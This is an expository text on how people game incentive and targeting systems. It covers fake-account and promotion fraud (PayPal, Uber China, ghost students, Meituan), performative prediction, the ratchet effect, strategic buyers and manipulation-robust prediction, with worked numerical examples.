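The operator of a fake account completes the required action whenever the system offers payment and never otherwise, so the account's uplift is 100 percentage points, the highest possible. Fake accounts therefore raise measured uplift, and a comparison with a holdout group confirms the increase instead of exposing the fraud. The same comparison does expose always-buyers who imitate hesitant customers, because they lower measured uplift.

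Suppose a payment app offers $10 to new users who make a first payment. It tests the offer on 20,000 newly opened accounts, giving it to a random half and holding out the rest. In each half, 8,000 accounts belong to real people and 2,000 are fake.

| Accounts in each half | Make a payment with the bonus | Make a payment without it | Uplift | Bonuses paid | Cost per extra active account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
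| 8,000 real people | 3,200 | 2,400 | 10 points | $32,000 | $40.00 |
| 2,000 fakes | 2,000 | 0 | 100 points | $20,000 | $10.00 |
| All 10,000 | 5,200 | 2,400 | 28 points | $52,000 | $18.57 |

The company sees only the bottom row, which looks excellent. The trial is also accurate, since the bonus did cause 2,800 more accounts to make a payment, but 2,000 of those accounts don't belong to anyone who will ever use the app.

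An uplift model makes this worse. If fake accounts have something in common, such as being opened minutes apart, the model will predict that such accounts respond very strongly. The program that divides the budget will then pay them first, because no real group costs less than their $10 per extra active account.

The company can get a different answer from the same trial if it waits a year and measures what each account earned the company, minus the account's bonus. Suppose each real person who makes a first payment brings in $50 over that year, and fake accounts bring in nothing.

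| Accounts in each half | Net value with the bonus | Net value without it | Effect per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real people | $128,000 | $120,000 | +$1.00 |
| 2,000 fakes | −$20,000 | $0 | −$10.00 |
| All 10,000 | $108,000 | $120,000 | −$1.20 |

The bonus now loses $12,000. It would have earned $8,000 without the fake accounts, and 800 of them, about 9% of accounts, would have been enough to cancel that profit. The company can learn all this without identifying which accounts are fake.

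The disadvantage is that the company has to wait. If it counts only the first month, a fraudster may find it worthwhile to keep the fake accounts active until the month ends. Whether the offer makes money also depends on how much the extra real customers are worth. If the 800 people who joined because of the bonus brought in $40 each instead of $50, the offer would earn nothing even without fake accounts.

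### PayPal's 4.5 million accounts

The payment company PayPal offered its first sign-up incentives in 2021, paying new customers up to $10 to open an account, Digital Commerce 360 reports. On an earnings call the following February, PayPal (2022) said it had found 4.5 million accounts that it believed were illegitimate, and it linked them to its growing use of incentive campaigns. A spokesman said bot farms had created many of them.

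John Rainey, the chief financial officer, called the number immaterial relative to PayPal's 426 million accounts, about 1% of the total. But it equaled 35% of the roughly 12.9 million active accounts PayPal had expected to add in the last quarter of 2021. Rainey said excluding the fake accounts was the biggest of three reasons PayPal missed that target.

PayPal closed the accounts and tried to recover the money, according to eMarketer's *Our PayPal Core Users Forecast still stands*. If each account had collected $10, the bonuses would have totaled $45 million.

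Rainey also said that the incentive programs were "very successful in generating account creation", but that the customers they attracted used PayPal less, were more likely to leave and did not bring the return the company required. He discussed this separately from the fakes, so real customers seem to have disappointed PayPal too. The company learned this by tracking what customers did in the months after they joined. It then dropped its goal of 750 million accounts and focused on getting existing customers to use the service more.

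Investors sued, alleging that PayPal's executives reported strong growth while knowing that the incentives had produced millions of illegitimate accounts. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case for good, according to A&O Shearman's *District of New Jersey dismisses with prejudice putative securities class action*. The dispute was over what the executives had told investors, not whether the accounts were fake.

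### Invented rides in China

In 2015 Uber was spending heavily to catch up with Didi Kuaidi, which had 78% of China's ride-hailing market to Uber's 11%. Uber gave free rides to new passengers and paid drivers bonuses of up to three times the fare, according to Macau Daily Times' *One driver explains how he's helping rip off Uber* (2015), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Drivers and people posing as passengers began to split this money without making the trips.

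One driver told China Daily that his first Uber order came from a stranger who did not want a ride. She offered him the 50 yuan from a new passenger's coupon if he paid her a commission of 25 yuan. He accepted, and during the fake trip he drove a real passenger for Didi, which paid him a subsidy of twice the fare.

Nobody outside the companies could say how common this was. Chinese media estimated that 30% to 40% of Uber's million daily bookings in China were fake. Uber told Bloomberg the share was below 10%, and a few weeks later put it at about 3%. The 3% came from Uber's own detection system, so it excludes fakes the system missed.

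Even 3% meant 30,000 fake bookings a day. Uber had cut its bonus per trip from 50 yuan to 30, so these bookings would have cost Uber 900,000 yuan a day. China Daily says the loss could exceed 2.7 million yuan, but then each fake ride would have to cost Uber 90 yuan. The lower bonus made fraud less profitable but didn't end it. Someone who bought an account for 15 yuan and used it once could still gain up to 15 yuan, down from 35.

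The fake trips also made the subsidies look more effective than they were. Uber told shareholders that it was providing almost a million trips a day in China, which Zhang Xu, an analyst at the research firm Analysys International, called "definitely exaggerated". Anyone who measured the effect of the bonuses by counting trips would have included all the fake ones.

Fake orders also hurt honest drivers. Liu Quanfeng, an Uber driver, received 31 bookings in one week but picked up only 11 passengers, which he blamed on fake orders. Uber withheld subsidies from drivers whose cancellation rate exceeded 55%. If his other 20 bookings were all canceled, his rate was 65%.

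Didi told Bloomberg that it had "almost no false bookings", partly because it paid drivers smaller incentives. ANZ Bluenotes reports that a Beijing court later sentenced two men, one to eight months in prison and the other to a year, for creating fake rides on Didi.

### Students who do not exist

Faking a student used to take much more work than faking a ride, because colleges expect students to hand in assignments. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged five people in a crackdown on "ghost students". It alleges that fraudsters used stolen identities and AI to enroll fake students, do their coursework and collect federal loans (Slashdot, *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans*, 2026).

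Unlike a coupon, student aid goes to people who meet the government's eligibility rules rather than those with the highest estimated uplift. But it is also meant to change behavior, and fakes distort its apparent effect in the same way. A ghost student enrolls only because aid is available, so a study that counted enrollments would treat that enrollment as a success for the aid.

AI lowers c, the cost of producing a convincing fake, which makes fraud profitable even when nearly all attempts fail. If keeping up a fake student takes $500 of someone's time and a successful one brings in $5,000, the fraudster breaks even with one success in ten. At $5 per student, one in a thousand is enough.

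The known totals are consistent with many attempts and few large payments. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that the FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student-aid accounts and more than $130 million in stolen money. That averages about $157 per account, so most accounts probably received nothing. California's community colleges identified 31.4% of their 2024 applications as fraudulent, and lost about $10 million in federal funding and $3 million in state funding. These totals include fraud committed without AI, and they do not show how much fraud AI has added.

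A fake PayPal account mainly costs PayPal money, but a ghost student can harm the person whose identity the fraudster stole. Some victims learn about the fraud only when a loan appears on their credit report. Ghost students may also take up places in real students' classes.

### How companies find linked accounts

A well-made fake account may look normal by itself, so companies look for groups of accounts that seem connected. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a company that paid a bonus to anyone who invited ten new users. Soon after the campaign began, the company noticed that several winners were sending their credits to the same account. Investigators combined records of bonuses, phones and invitations into a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins accounts that share something.

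Some people open several accounts on Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform with more than 190 million users, typically to collect bonus offers. *FENCE* (Upreti and Thukral, 2023) describes how Dream11's system predicts which accounts are connected and groups them into clusters. Human reviewers check the results and supply corrected examples for training.

The most detailed public account is *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han et al., 2025), which studied 315 cases of promotion abuse on Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. The cases date from the second half of 2024 and involved 5,373 people. Some organizers recruited customers to buy subsidized milk, beer or cooking oil beyond the limit for one account, then resold the goods. Some local dealers arranged or invented sales to collect cashback from Meituan. The paper calls all of this fraud, although buying real goods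 through a friend's real account is closer to gaming.

Most participants were not professionals. Of all participants, 82% had also made ordinary purchases in the previous month, so a system that looked only for accounts with no genuine activity would miss them. Some were friends or relatives of an organizer and did not know the rules.

Meituan's system connects two accounts if they buy the same product on the same day and have something else in common, such as a store, a delivery or a shared link. Repeated connections count for more. A neural network then picks out accounts with unusual patterns of connections, and the system adds others that are strongly connected to them.

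During a one-week live test in November 2024, the system blocked an average of 72,734 transactions a day and saved Meituan $27,945 a day, or about 38 cents per blocked transaction. Li and colleagues report a precision of 93%, meaning that 93% of the accounts it flagged were flagged correctly. They checked this against Meituan's own rules for grading risk, so the figure measures agreement with those rules and is not independent proof of cheating.

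### What wrongful blocking costs

A fraud detector with a small error rate can still flag many honest people, because they greatly outnumber the fraudsters. Meituan's list of known fraudsters covers about 1.5% of its users. Suppose a company has a million users and the same share of fraudsters, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 13,500 fraudsters and 9,850 honest people, so about 42% of the flagged accounts will belong to honest people.

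The payment app in the earlier example gains from blocking an account only if the chance that the account is fake exceeds about 62%. Blocking a fake account saves the $10 bonus, but blocking a real newcomer costs the app an average of $16 (the $128,000 in net value divided among 8,000 people). This calculation counts only the company's losses, and an honest user who loses access to money or work may suffer far more than $16 in harm.

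In a test on one week of Meituan's data, the system correctly flagged about 86,000 accounts and wrongly flagged an estimated 8,431. When Li and colleagues examined the largest groups of mistakes, they found customers who happened to shop at the same store as an organized group and could be flagged because of that group's activity. Most had bought the same popular goods.

Meituan limits the damage by not punishing people for the links alone. It also applies a separate set of rules based on how often they bought and how much they spent, and rated only 479 of the 8,431 as medium risk under those rules. Li and colleagues call that acceptable for the platform. But in a case they describe elsewhere in the paper, a medium-risk rating led to a one-month ban.

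In that case, 319 users and three dealers cost Meituan $1,023, or about $3.20 per user. Meituan banned 162 users for six months and 101 for one month, and warned the other 56. The penalties may deter organizers, but six months is a long ban for someone who placed a few orders as a favor to a shopkeeper.

Companies may also demand more proof from everyone. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes buyers who claim refunds with AI-generated photos of damaged goods. In another case, a seller noticed that the crabs in a buyer's video had the wrong number of legs, and police detained the buyer after confirming that the video was AI-generated. Tools for detecting fakes still make mistakes. Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025) reports that retailers are considering stricter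 return policies, which would make refunds harder for honest shoppers to get too.

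## What happens as the system and its users keep adapting

A company that pays people also collects the records it will use to train its next model. Those records show people who have already reacted to the payments. For a shop that sends coupons to people who abandon their carts, the cycle runs like this:

1. The system sends coupons to people who leave their carts.
2. Some always-buyers hear about the coupons and start leaving their carts too.
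3. The shop's records now show that cart-leavers respond less to coupons than they used to.
4. Retraining lowers their estimated uplift, so the system sends them fewer coupons.
5. Waiting pays less than before, some always-buyers go back to buying at once, and the records change again.

In one version of Munro's coupon game, each customer who would buy anyway would give up between $0 and $5 to avoid the trouble of leaving a cart. A shop that pays either everyone who leaves a cart or nobody will keep switching the program on and off.

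A more cautious shop might adjust in steps. Suppose it regularly tests how much more profit per customer it would make by paying all its current cart-leavers instead of none. For each extra dollar, it raises the share of cart-leavers it pays by 20 percentage points. Always-buyers then have time to adjust before the next test.

| Round | Cart-leavers paid | Always-buyers who leave their carts | Gain the test finds | Actual profit per customer |
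|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | $1.88 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | $0.94 | $5.35 |
| 2 | 56.3% | 56.3% | $0.47 | $5.26 |
| 3 | 65.6% | 65.6% | $0.23 | $5.15 |
| 4 | 70.3% | 70.3% | $0.12 | $5.08 |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% | $0 | $5.00 |

The first adjustment happens to produce the best possible rule. But the next test still shows that coupons add to profit, so the shop sends more and attracts more always-buyers. Although every test is accurate, the shop keeps expanding until it reaches 75%, where the average coupon adds nothing and the shop earns exactly what it would earn without coupons.

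### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cycles. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people produce when the company uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one record z. Retraining takes the data that the current model produced and finds the settings that would have done best on them:

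θ_new = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_old).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ),

so that the calculation includes the model's own effect on the data. In the coupon example, where the loss is lost profit, paying 75% of cart-leavers is stable and paying 37.5% is optimal. In general, a model can be either one without being the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

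Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same mathematics applies to a bank that lends to two groups of equal size, one safer and one riskier. Suppose the bank predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the safer group and 0.5 − θ of the riskier group will repay. A higher predicted share brings a group lower interest rates, which make repayment easier, so the actual shares are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

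If the bank first predicts that 70% of the safer group will repay, 74% do. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. The predictions settle at 75%, and exactly 75% repay. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83.3%, while only 76.7% repay. Its predictions are wrong on average, but they make borrowers easier to predict, because more of the safer group repays and more of the riskier group defaults. So an "optimal" model is optimal only by the measure the company chose, and this one is worse for risky borrowers.

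Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining settles down. Their condition is

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is large if the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best settings. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2.

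Retraining can fail to settle if people respond too strongly or if the loss has no curvature. The coupon shop has the second problem because its profit from the customers who leave their carts today is linear in the share of them it pays. Full retraining therefore always jumps to paying everyone or no one. Smaller steps prevented the jumps but led to a rule that earned no extra profit.

The same theory shows that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how strongly the loss depends on the data. If people barely respond to the model (small ε) or the loss curves sharply (large γ), a company loses little by settling for a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the two can otherwise be far apart. It identifies conditions under which the performative risk PR(θ) has only one minimum, so that a company can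 search for the optimal model directly instead of retraining until nothing changes.

All of this assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the company uses it. This assumption fails if people remember earlier offers or plan for later ones.

### The ratchet effect

People who plan ahead have a reason to hide how little it would take to persuade them. Economists first studied this in centrally planned economies, where a factory that produced a lot one year could expect a more demanding target the next. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who cannot promise to ignore what past output reveals. Firms then produce less than they could. The planner may pay more for extra output than would make sense in a single year, to get firms to reveal what they can do.

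The same thing can happen in an incentive-targeting system. Suppose a city pays commuters to leave their cars at home for a week. A flexible commuter would do it for $3 and a reluctant one for $8, but the city cannot tell them apart, so it begins by offering everyone $5. If the flexible commuter accepts, she gains $2 that week, and the city offers her only $3 from then on. If she refuses, the city concludes that she is reluctant and offers her $8, so she gains $5 in every later week. She will refuse the first offer unless she cares much less about next week than about this one.

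The city could pay her more at the start to make up for what she loses by accepting. If there is only one later week, and she values a payment then as much as one now, the first offer has to be $8, but the reluctant commuter would accept that too. With more weeks to come, the first offer has to be even higher. The reluctant commuter would then take the one large payment and refuse the small offers that follow, so the city couldn't tell from the first acceptance which kind of commuter it was paying.

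Tirole and Laffont (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that when a payer and a worker meet twice, some workers of different ability will behave alike in the first period, whatever the payer offers. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* extends the analysis to relationships that may never end. If both sides are extremely patient and productive workers are rare enough, the payer offers everyone the same contract and never learns who is productive.

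Experiments suggest that people do hold back, though not always. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory when the labor market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favored firms or workers.

How much people hold back also depends on whose behavior the payer learns from. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people by the piece for a real task and found strong evidence that they restricted their output. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), an earlier version of the study, found little restriction when the payer judged a whole group's output together, unless the workers could communicate. One person in a large group has little influence on the average, so holding back costs her money and barely changes what the payer learns.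 The DoorDash drivers overcame this by agreeing to refuse low offers together.

Evidence from real companies is less clear. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised managers' targets after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next target easier to meet, so the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. The managers had continuing relationships with their employers, but a shopper who gets automated coupons may have no similar relationship.

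### Buyers who refuse early prices

A seller that uses software to learn what a customer will pay faces the same difficulty. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies online advertising exchanges, where one advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day from the same website. The seller names a price for each slot, and the buyer accepts or refuses. A buyer who refuses early prices will see lower ones later.

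The usual way to judge a learning algorithm doesn't account for buyers who refuse prices to bring later ones down. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best single price would have earned, given the buyer's actual decisions. If a slot is worth 50 cents to a buyer but she refuses every price above a penny, the best price in hindsight is a penny, so an algorithm that learns to charge a penny gets a nearly perfect score. Amin and colleagues instead measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best price would have earned from an honest buyer, who in this example would accept any price up to 50 cents.

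One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each purchase. Suppose the highest price is $1 and there are 10,000 rounds. Their formula then sets the reduction at about 1%. The table shows what happens if every slot is worth 50 cents to the buyer, who knows the algorithm and chooses when to start buying.

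| How the buyer values the future | Refusals before she buys | Price she then pays | Seller's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70 | 49.8 cents | $4,948 |
| Each round counts 10% less than the one before | 79 | 45.6 cents | $4,520 |
| Each round counts 0.1% less than the one before | 310 | 4.6 cents | $443 |

The impatient buyers pay close to full value, but the patient one gives up 310 rounds and then pays less than a tenth of full value. No algorithm can completely solve this problem. Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm's strategic regret is at least proportional to the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights she places on each round. If she values every round equally, the seller loses a fixed share of its revenue however long it learns. If her horizon is short compared with the seller's, the average loss per round can shrink toward zero.

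Advertisers are often impatient. An ad for a new film, for example, is almost worthless long after the premiere. Even so, Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that strategic bidding had reduced sellers' revenue in auctions for search ads. A shopper who ignores 10% coupons until the shop sends her one for 20% uses the same strategy, but she must go without the product while she waits.

The strategy also depends on the seller recognizing the buyer. If each buyer appears only once and the price depends only on earlier buyers, she gains nothing by refusing a good price. When prices are personalized, she has a reason to refuse, because her past choices determine what she pays.

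Amin and colleagues' other algorithm tries out several prices, then charges the most successful one for the rest of the phase. Purchases after the trial do not affect later prices, so the buyer has no reason to refuse a worthwhile one. She can still mislead the seller by refusing worthwhile purchases during the trial, but the longer the trial lasts, the more of them she has to give up.

### Customers who remember good discounts

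People can also adapt without trying to influence the system. A customer who got 20% off on Monday may find 12% off on Wednesday unattractive. Baek and colleagues model this with a reference value, the best discount a customer has received in the past few days. The higher this value is, the less likely she is to buy with any given coupon today.

They looked for this effect among 150,000 of the home-decor retailer's customers, who each received a random coupon of 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% every day for 11 days. They compared customers whose best recent coupon was 12% or 15% with those who had recently received one of 17% or 20%. When "recent" meant the past five days, the first group was 70% more likely to buy than the second if that day's coupon was small, and 56% more likely if it was large. When it meant the past three days, the first group was 7% more likely to buy with a small coupon and 1%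 less likely with a large one.

The direction of these differences is plausible, but their sizes are very uncertain. The largest, 137%, is for customers who had received no coupon above 15% for a week and got another small one that day. A week like that has a 1 in 128 chance of happening, so there were at most about 6,400 such cases. Customers bought something on fewer than one day in 1,000, so at the average rate those cases would include only about six purchases.

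Memory is one possible explanation, but customers may also buy less after a good discount because they no longer need the item. Someone who needed a lamp and bought it with Monday's 20% coupon does not need another on Wednesday. The random coupons can show that a good discount reduces later purchases, but not whether this happens because customers are disappointed or because they have already bought what they wanted.

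If the model is right, a retailer can earn more by varying its discounts than by repeating the one that works best today. Baek and colleagues give the example of a customer who remembers three days and receives a repeating cycle of discounts: 15%, 15%, 15%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 20%. The table applies this cycle to 10,000 customers, each of whom would spend $100 before the discount. The numbers of buyers are made up.

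| Day | Coupon | Best coupon in the past three days | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 10 | $850 |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 10 | $850 |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 10 | $850 |
| 4 | 12% | 15% | 9 | $792 |
| 5 | 12% | 15% | 9 | $792 |
| 6 | 12% | 15% | 9 | $792 |
| 7 | 20% | 12% | 30 | $2,400 |

By day 7, customers remember no discount better than 12%, so the 20% coupon attracts many of them. Revenue averages $1,047 a day. Suppose only 12 customers a day would buy if the retailer sent the 20% coupon every day. The retailer would then earn $960 a day.

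The 15% days let the retailer lower customers' expectations gradually. If only 5 customers a day would accept 12% while they still remembered 20%, going straight from 20% to three days of 12% would reduce the average to $930.

A system that maximizes the next day's revenue would not find this cycle. Once customers remember a 20% coupon, sending another earns $960 the next day, compared with $850 for a 15% coupon and $440 for a 12% one. The system therefore sends 20% every day, so customers keep remembering it and smaller coupons keep failing. This rule is stable but earns 8% less than the cycle.

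Baek and colleagues prove that some cycle of this general shape is always best in their model. When the discount gets worse, the retailer repeats the new one for as many days as customers remember, but when it gets better, the retailer offers the new one only once. The best discounts and their order depend on the customers, so the seven-day cycle is only an example.

The model assumes that customers respond to past discounts but don't anticipate future ones. If a 20% coupon arrived every Sunday, some customers would notice and wait for it, so some of Sunday's extra sales would replace sales on other days. The retailer never tested such a cycle. At the end of 2024, it stopped personalizing discounts and began offering everyone the largest one every day.

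### When imitation costs more than it earns

These results suggest that patient people can easily exploit a system that learns from them. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue that much earlier research makes such manipulation look too easy, because it assumes that the payer will believe any false profile a person reports. If the system infers profiles from past choices instead, someone faking a profile has to keep making choices she dislikes.

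In one model, a public authority offers people money to choose a sustainable option, such as cycling. It knows a few possible profiles and has announced a payment for each. Before every trip, it offers the payment for the profile that best fits the person's past choices. Someone who likes cycling would get little or nothing, so she may pretend to be a committed driver.

Pretending has a cost, because she gives up bike rides she would have enjoyed. The benefit is that the system becomes more likely to offer her a large payment. Araldo and colleagues prove that her expected gain on trip t is at most

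R × √( (t − 1) × I / 2 ).

R is how much more she would benefit per trip, on average, from the largest payment than from the smallest while she keeps pretending. I measures how much one choice can reveal about whether she is acting as a cyclist or a driver. If the two profiles behave almost alike, I is small and the system can hardly tell them apart, so pretending does little to change her payment. But imitating a similar profile also requires her to give up less, so similarity alone does not determine whether she gains by pretending.

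If C is the smallest cost of pretending on any trip, the bound guarantees that imitation loses money on every trip for which

t < 1 + (2 / I) × (C / R)².

The guarantee covers only early trips because the system becomes surer of the false profile as evidence accumulates.

Araldo and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on London travel records from 2012 to 2015. They fitted three profiles, one favoring cycling, one public transport and one driving, and calculated the best payment per bike trip as nothing, 15 pence and 91 pence respectively. They then ran 100 simulations of a cyclist making 18 trips.

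| How the system assigns profiles | Profile the cyclist imitates | Gain over 18 trips | Cost of pretending | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes her at once | Public transport | £1.47 | £0 | +£1.47 |
| Believes her at once | Driving | £10.04 | £0 | +£10.04 |
| Learns from her choices | Public transport | £0.36 | £3.34 | −£2.99 |
| Learns from her choices | Driving | £0.49 | £3.36 | −£2.87 |

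This result comes mostly from how rarely the fitted drivers cycle, not from slow learning. They cycle on fewer than 5% of trips even when a ride earns them 91 pence, so someone who faithfully imitates them almost never collects the money. By the paper's figures, the gain R is about 4.7 pence a trip and the cost C is about 17.5 pence. The formula guarantees a loss only for about the first 25 trips, but imitation keeps losing money after that because the gain never covers the cost. Araldo and colleagues' own long-run calculation also gives a loss, averaging 13 pence a trip for a cyclist who imitates a driver.

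The result therefore depends heavily on their assumption that an impostor chooses one profile and sticks to it. They argue that ordinary people do not work out complicated long-term plans, but a very simple plan would beat their system. The system offers nothing for the first trip, and under its rules a single trip by car or bus makes driving the most likely profile. Giving up one ride costs a cyclist 36 pence, but she is then offered 91 pence for the next. If she takes it, she is 55 pence ahead. The system then classifies her as a cyclist again, and repeating the trick would cost more than it earns.

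The model also assumes that the authority never changes its rules, so it leaves out retraining. Araldo and colleagues consider fixed rules necessary for public acceptance. The travel records used to fit the profiles contain fewer than two trips per person, so they cannot show how consistently people behave over 18 trips.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) models a person who can adjust her manipulation in every round, up to a limit on the total. If she does not manipulate, the payer's total loss from learning her type grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the loss over a million rounds is roughly twice the loss over a thousand. If the limit allows some manipulation in every round, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever learning method the payer uses. The proof relies on the fact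 that a payer who can accurately distinguish two similar types gives one of them a reason to imitate the other.

However, manipulation can help the payer. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the payer's estimates are biased from the start, and a little manipulation happens to push them closer to the truth. The payer's loss falls at first and rises only when the person can manipulate more.

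## Payment rules that are harder to game

Retraining responds to manipulation after it has happened. A payer can also plan for manipulation by choosing a rule that people gain little from gaming, or one that still picks out the right people after they have tried to game it. Random coupons and additive surge pay are two such rules. Other options are to give less weight to easily faked behavior, require more of it, offer people a choice of deals, or change when the money arrives.

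### Giving less weight to behavior that is easy to fake

Many Kenyan lenders base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to learn which habits raise their score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

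Their method starts with how a person responds to a rule. Suppose a payer adds β cents to someone's payment for each text message she sends. Each text she sends beyond her usual number is more trouble than the last. If d extra texts are ½cd² cents' worth of trouble to her, she gains most by sending d = β/c of them. The number c is the manipulation cost of texting.

Let x be the number of texts she would naturally send, and y the payment she ought to get. A standard model chooses the base payment α and the weight β that minimize

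E[ (y − α − βx)² ].

The method of Björkegren and colleagues, which they call strategy-robust, minimizes

E[ (y − α − β(x + β/c))² ].

The second formula accounts for people changing how many texts they send when the weight on texts changes. In performative prediction terms, it is designed to find the optimal rule instead of a stable one.

Gaming harms the predictions mainly because c differs between people. If c were the same for everybody, everyone would send the same number of extra texts, and the payer could lower α to make up for them. But suppose two people would naturally send 50 texts each, and at a weight of 1 cent one sends 10 extra and the other 40. They deserve the same payment, yet the second gets 30 cents more. At half a cent, they send 5 and 20 extra texts, and the gap shrinks to 7.5 cents. Halving the weight cuts this undeserved difference by three-quarters, but it cuts differences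 that reflect people's natural behavior only by half. This is why the method reduces the weight on easily faked behavior but doesn't always remove it.

To show how much this can matter, the researchers ran a simulation with three behaviors and deliberately made manipulation severe. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. With retraining, the error swung between high and low values and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule did worse on the original data, with an error of 7.3, but its error was 6.9 after people responded. In milder simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

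### Measuring what it costs to fake a behavior

To use this method, a payer has to know c for each behavior. Björkegren and colleagues measured it with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi. They installed an app on 1,557 people's phones to record more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. In some weeks participants got a fixed payment whatever they did. In others the app offered them a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. Comparing the weeks shows how much a given payment changes each behavior.

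| Behavior | Estimated c | Extra actions a week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Adding a second to the average call | 3.1 million | Almost none |

The order makes sense because texts are cheap, calls cost more, and receiving a call takes another person's help. But the individual figures are rough. A simpler analysis found that people sent 24.5 more texts for each cent on offer, with a standard error of 16. The enormous cost figure for longer calls means that participants did not measurably lengthen them, which doesn't prove that they couldn't.

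Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. The most skilled tenth found it at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it only 9% easier than the rest, so asking people whether they were good with technology would not have identified the best gamers.

An experiment like this is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The study's online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), shows that these people underestimated how much behaviors differ in how hard they are to fake. Their guesses implied that a call was about 1.4 times as hard to fake as a text, but in the experiment it was 14 times as hard. A rule for predicting income built on these guesses would still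 have achieved about four-fifths of the expected improvement, while a rule for predicting intelligence would have achieved none.

### What happened when people learned the rule

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. Some people saw only the goal, while others also saw the exact formula and an earnings calculator.

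The standard formula for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust formula kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents, added a similar penalty for evening texts, and ignored texts received. Based on the estimated costs, the standard penalty would lead people to send 11 fewer texts a week, while the robust formula's general penalty would lead them to send only 3 fewer.

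People who didn't see the formula guessed badly at what it rewarded. Those trying to look rich made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw the formula made more calls and sent fewer texts. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but across all the characteristics, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people knew the formula, compared with 39% when they did not.

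The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, averaged over all the characteristics. (It is a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's by 11%. A payer who switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust rule would see error rise by only 9.3%. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which used fewer characteristics, reported this last figure as 8%.

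The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be luck when all the characteristics are combined, but the experiment was too small to tell for income alone. Phone use was a poor guide to income, explaining less than 3% of the differences between people. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have increased the error by only about 1%, while in the model, disclosing the standard income rule would increase it by 3.6%. If a signal is this weak and people can game it, a payer may do better to ignore it.

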